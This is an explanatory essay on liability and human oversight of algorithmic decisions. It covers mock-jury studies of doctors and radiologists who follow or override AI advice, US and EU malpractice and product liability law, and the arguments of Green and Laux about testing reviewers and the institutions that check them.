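Legal blame depends on what other people think a careful professional would have done. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every scenario. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

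Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
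|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

These results suggest that fear of lawsuits could lead doctors to follow bad AI advice. Legal scholars had worried about the reverse, that it would lead doctors to ignore good but unusual advice. In 2020, the AI's agreement raised a doctor's average rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while choosing the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. In 2023, the AI's agreement raised the rating among American adults by 0.42 points. They may have become less impressed by AI, though two surveys are not enough to establish a trend. Among the German physicians, the AI's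 agreement made a clear difference to the rating only when the doctor gave the unusual dose.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented cases against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned. The share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

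The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. Some extra blame is reasonable when she had a warning, because a warning is a reason to look again. But the jurors heard only about a correct warning. The reviewer in the earlier example dismissed eight false alarms for every correct one, and a jury would probably hear only about the correct one.

Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the scans it cleared contained an abnormality reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

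The radiologist's workflow also affected how mock jurors judged her. In a follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, she again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of mock jurors thought she had breached her duty if she had read the scan once, but 53% if she had read it twice. A hospital may also reduce anchoring by having her do the first reading before she sees the AI's output. However, a second reading takes time, and the jurors' judgments do not show that it finds more bleeds.

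None of these participants heard rival experts or argued with other jurors. Most radiology lawsuits never reach a trial, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* points out. But lawyers negotiating a settlement still have to guess what a jury would do.

### How expected blame changes a review

Tobia and colleagues divide a doctor's legal risk into two parts:

legal risk = chance that her decision harms the patient × chance that she is liable if it does.

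Suppose that when a patient is harmed, a jury would find her liable 50% of the time if she had followed the AI and 75% if she had overridden it, the figures from the brain-bleed case. Overriding then reduces her legal risk only if it cuts the chance of harm by more than a third. If following the AI would harm 6 patients in 100 and overriding it would harm 5, she should override for the patients' sake, but her legal risk would rise from 3% to 3.75%.

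A radiologist who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to confirm doubtful AI flags, even if this sends more healthy patients for further tests. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer could find a flag she dismissed. In Penn State Health's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), one of the researchers behind the mock-jury studies also warns that expecting blame pushes radiologists to defer to AI, which may harm patients.

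Expected blame can also push a reviewer to override. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone may face public anger if that person commits a crime, and Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode release recommendations and detained people instead. But in Kentucky, a lenient recommendation seems to have shielded judges from blame. Official guidance can also encourage overrides, because some data protection authorities warn that they may treat decisions as fully automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. An employer who takes that warning literally has a reason to want some overrides, whether or not they are right.

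### What the law says about damages

In the US and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. AI does not change these elements. In radiology, the doctor who signed the report is still the obvious defendant, and her employer is usually liable for her negligence too. A hospital may also be negligent in its own right, for instance if it installed a tool without testing it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that the law has traditionally placed liability on clinicians, and that opaque software makes it harder to prove what caused an error.

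Suing the manufacturer is difficult in the United States. Product liability there is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* blocks many state claims about devices that have passed the FDA's full premarket approval. Most AI devices reach the market through a quicker clearance process, which gives their makers less protection from such claims.

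The learned-intermediary rule, which lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, makes sense for a drug because the doctor can weigh a known side effect against a patient's needs. It suits AI less well because the warning may be to check every result, which a doctor with two minutes per patient cannot do.

EU law is becoming more favourable to patients. The Product Liability Directive adopted in 2024 explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

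The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It could help a patient injured because a faulty tool missed a bleed, but not someone who lost only money because a lender refused him a loan. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

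The AI Act does not settle how to divide blame either. It makes providers responsible for helping overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a vendor can put a warning on the screen but cannot control how many scans a hospital has its radiologists read per hour.

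Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible when AI is involved in harm. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In the US, criminal defendants have less chance of damages than patients, because judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial decisions. A defendant whom a judge detains because of a faulty risk score can appeal, but may have nobody to sue.

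### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Lawsuits come after the harm, but Green is more concerned with the policies that put reviewers in this position. He collected 41 documents that regulate or guide human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned US risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
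|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can avoid the limits by adding someone who approves everything |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on face recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and the measures they suggest do not reliably help |

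Policies that call for meaningful involvement suggest that a reviewer should be free to disagree with the algorithm, should understand it and should consider all the relevant information. Green argues that none of these is enough. Judges are already free to disagree with risk scores, but they often use that freedom badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. People who try to consider everything still give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, often without noticing. Training reduces this automation bias but does not eliminate it. When police in London used live facial recognition, they judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

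He also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own, yet agencies give this task to staff whom the algorithm already outperforms.

Green says that the "vast majority" of research shows that people cannot provide the oversight these policies ask for. That was a defensible reading in 2022, and the average results in later meta-analyses are consistent with it. But he acknowledges that call screeners in Allegheny County caught many errors, and some lending experiments have since found reviewers who improved on an algorithm. Agencies have good reason not to assume that oversight works, but the evidence doesn't justify ruling it out.

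The rest of his argument depends only on this weaker claim. If a law lets an agency use a risky algorithm as long as a human reviews it, and nobody checks whether the review works, then the reviewer makes the system look safe without making it safer. Green calls this a false sense of security. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers got. When critics raised its limitations, the agency described it as a "second opinion" for human staff. The agency could then leave staff to take the blame for the algorithm's failures while still taking credit for its successes.

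Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin court praised risk scores for improving sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score cannot improve sentencing if it never changes a sentence, and that the court should have kept the score out of the courtroom if it did not trust it to affect sentences. Similarly, he argues that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or abandoned.

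Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not justify every system. They could correct a tool's errors, but they could not make it fair to use a tool that unjustly expands surveillance, and their success would make it harder to argue against using the tool at all.

### What agencies would have to prove

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm before using it. Some uses, such as police face recognition, would be forbidden. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how thoroughly the algorithm has been tested. Software could decide mostly or entirely alone if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People would decide without the algorithm if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people would also decide without it unless rigorous research showed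 that it helped them.

The agency would also have to test the reviewers. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on laypeople, then testing the professionals who would do the job. If both sets of results were good, the agency could introduce the system and keep monitoring how staff used it, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The agency would then publish its case for using the system and need approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval, following a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology. Federal agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as they do for new regulations. If the system later caused harm, people could ask why the agency adopted it, and not just why a reviewer missed the error. Reviewers would still answer for their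 conduct, but only for what they could reasonably be expected to do.

This test would be demanding, as Dane County's pretrial score shows. The trial found no detectable benefit, so the county would have had little basis for approving the score. But it learned this only by using the score in real hearings, and the final results took years to appear. A workable rule would have to let agencies run limited trials before approval and set a date when use ends unless the results justify continuing.

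### Checks on the overseers

Green's proposal requires someone to check the algorithm and its reviewers, but whoever does this may also be incompetent or biased. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, separates first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it takes effect, from second-degree overseers such as auditors and appeal bodies, who can only correct it afterwards. He starts from the possibility that either may lack skill or have bad incentives.

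Laux borrows his solution from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters do not have to assume that politicians are honest, because elections and courts limit the damage if they are not. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. (A "limited competence" here means limited powers.)

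Some of these principles conflict. Laux suggests rotating auditors, because an auditor who wants a developer's next contract may be lenient. But rotation gives auditors less time to learn how a complicated system works, so he recommends some rotation, with a minimum standard of skill.

The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches, which makes it harder for one dishonest or careless person to cause harm. Laux argues that improving accuracy would require a third person. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority will be right about 90% of the time. But three detectives comparing the same two similar faces would not make independent mistakes, so a third would help much less. Groups can also amplify their members' errors.

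Laux largely agrees with Green that agencies should justify their oversight with evidence, but warns against false certainty. Everyone can agree to count deaths and injuries, but it is much harder to measure whether reviewers protect fundamental rights, because people disagree about what makes a decision fair. For example, a report on a pretrial score could contain precise error rates and still conceal a contested choice about how many people to detain.

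### What institutions may get wrong

Institutions can fail just as reviewers do. Many hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model without independent evidence, and Detroit's police department used face recognition despite public opposition. Companies may also influence the rules for checking their own products. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the AI Act relies so heavily on technical standards and conformity assessments that it may shift regulatory power to private actors.

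Even honest institutions may lack the expertise to judge AI systems. Elected bodies often struggle to understand the systems they are supposed to govern, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). A county council asked to approve a risk score might have nobody who can tell a sound experiment from a poor one, so it might depend on the agency that wants the score or the company that sells it. The council's approval could then create the same false sense of security that Green finds in human review.

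Another objection is that institutions look at averages. An agency can show that its model is right 90% of the time, but this does not help the tenth person, who missed a hearing because he was in hospital. Someone has to listen to him and be able to change the result. Green himself cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who holds that individual justice needs human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context.

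If Susienka is right that institutions owe people a human decision for its own sake, no amount of testing or public approval can replace it. Green's proposal could partly accommodate this view, because it would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mostly or entirely to people. But a supporter of Susienka's view would object to software deciding a matter of liberty even if the decision followed fixed rules and the software had passed every test.

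### Where the approaches fit together

Green would keep human reviewers but stop treating their presence as proof of safety. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly argues that human oversight is still a necessary safeguard, but that current rules rest on doubtful assumptions about what people can judge and know. Institutional checks and individual review can therefore complement each other if each performs functions the other cannot.

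A lender could extend its existing model validation to the people who use the model. Before using a new credit model, it would test whether its underwriters make better decisions with the model than the model makes alone. Auditors who do not depend on the lender for their next contract would repeat the test with planted errors and a sample of real decisions. The underwriters would concentrate on cases where they have information the model lacks. A refused applicant could present new evidence to someone with the power to reverse the refusal.

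Such checks may reassure people less than they should, since Bracic's respondents valued FDA approval less than a clinician's presence. But the checks would make it easier to divide the blame. For example, an underwriter who has to sign 500 files a day but has time to read only 120 should answer for careless mistakes in the files she read. The managers who set the quota should answer for the other 380, and the lender should put that in writing before she signs any of them.
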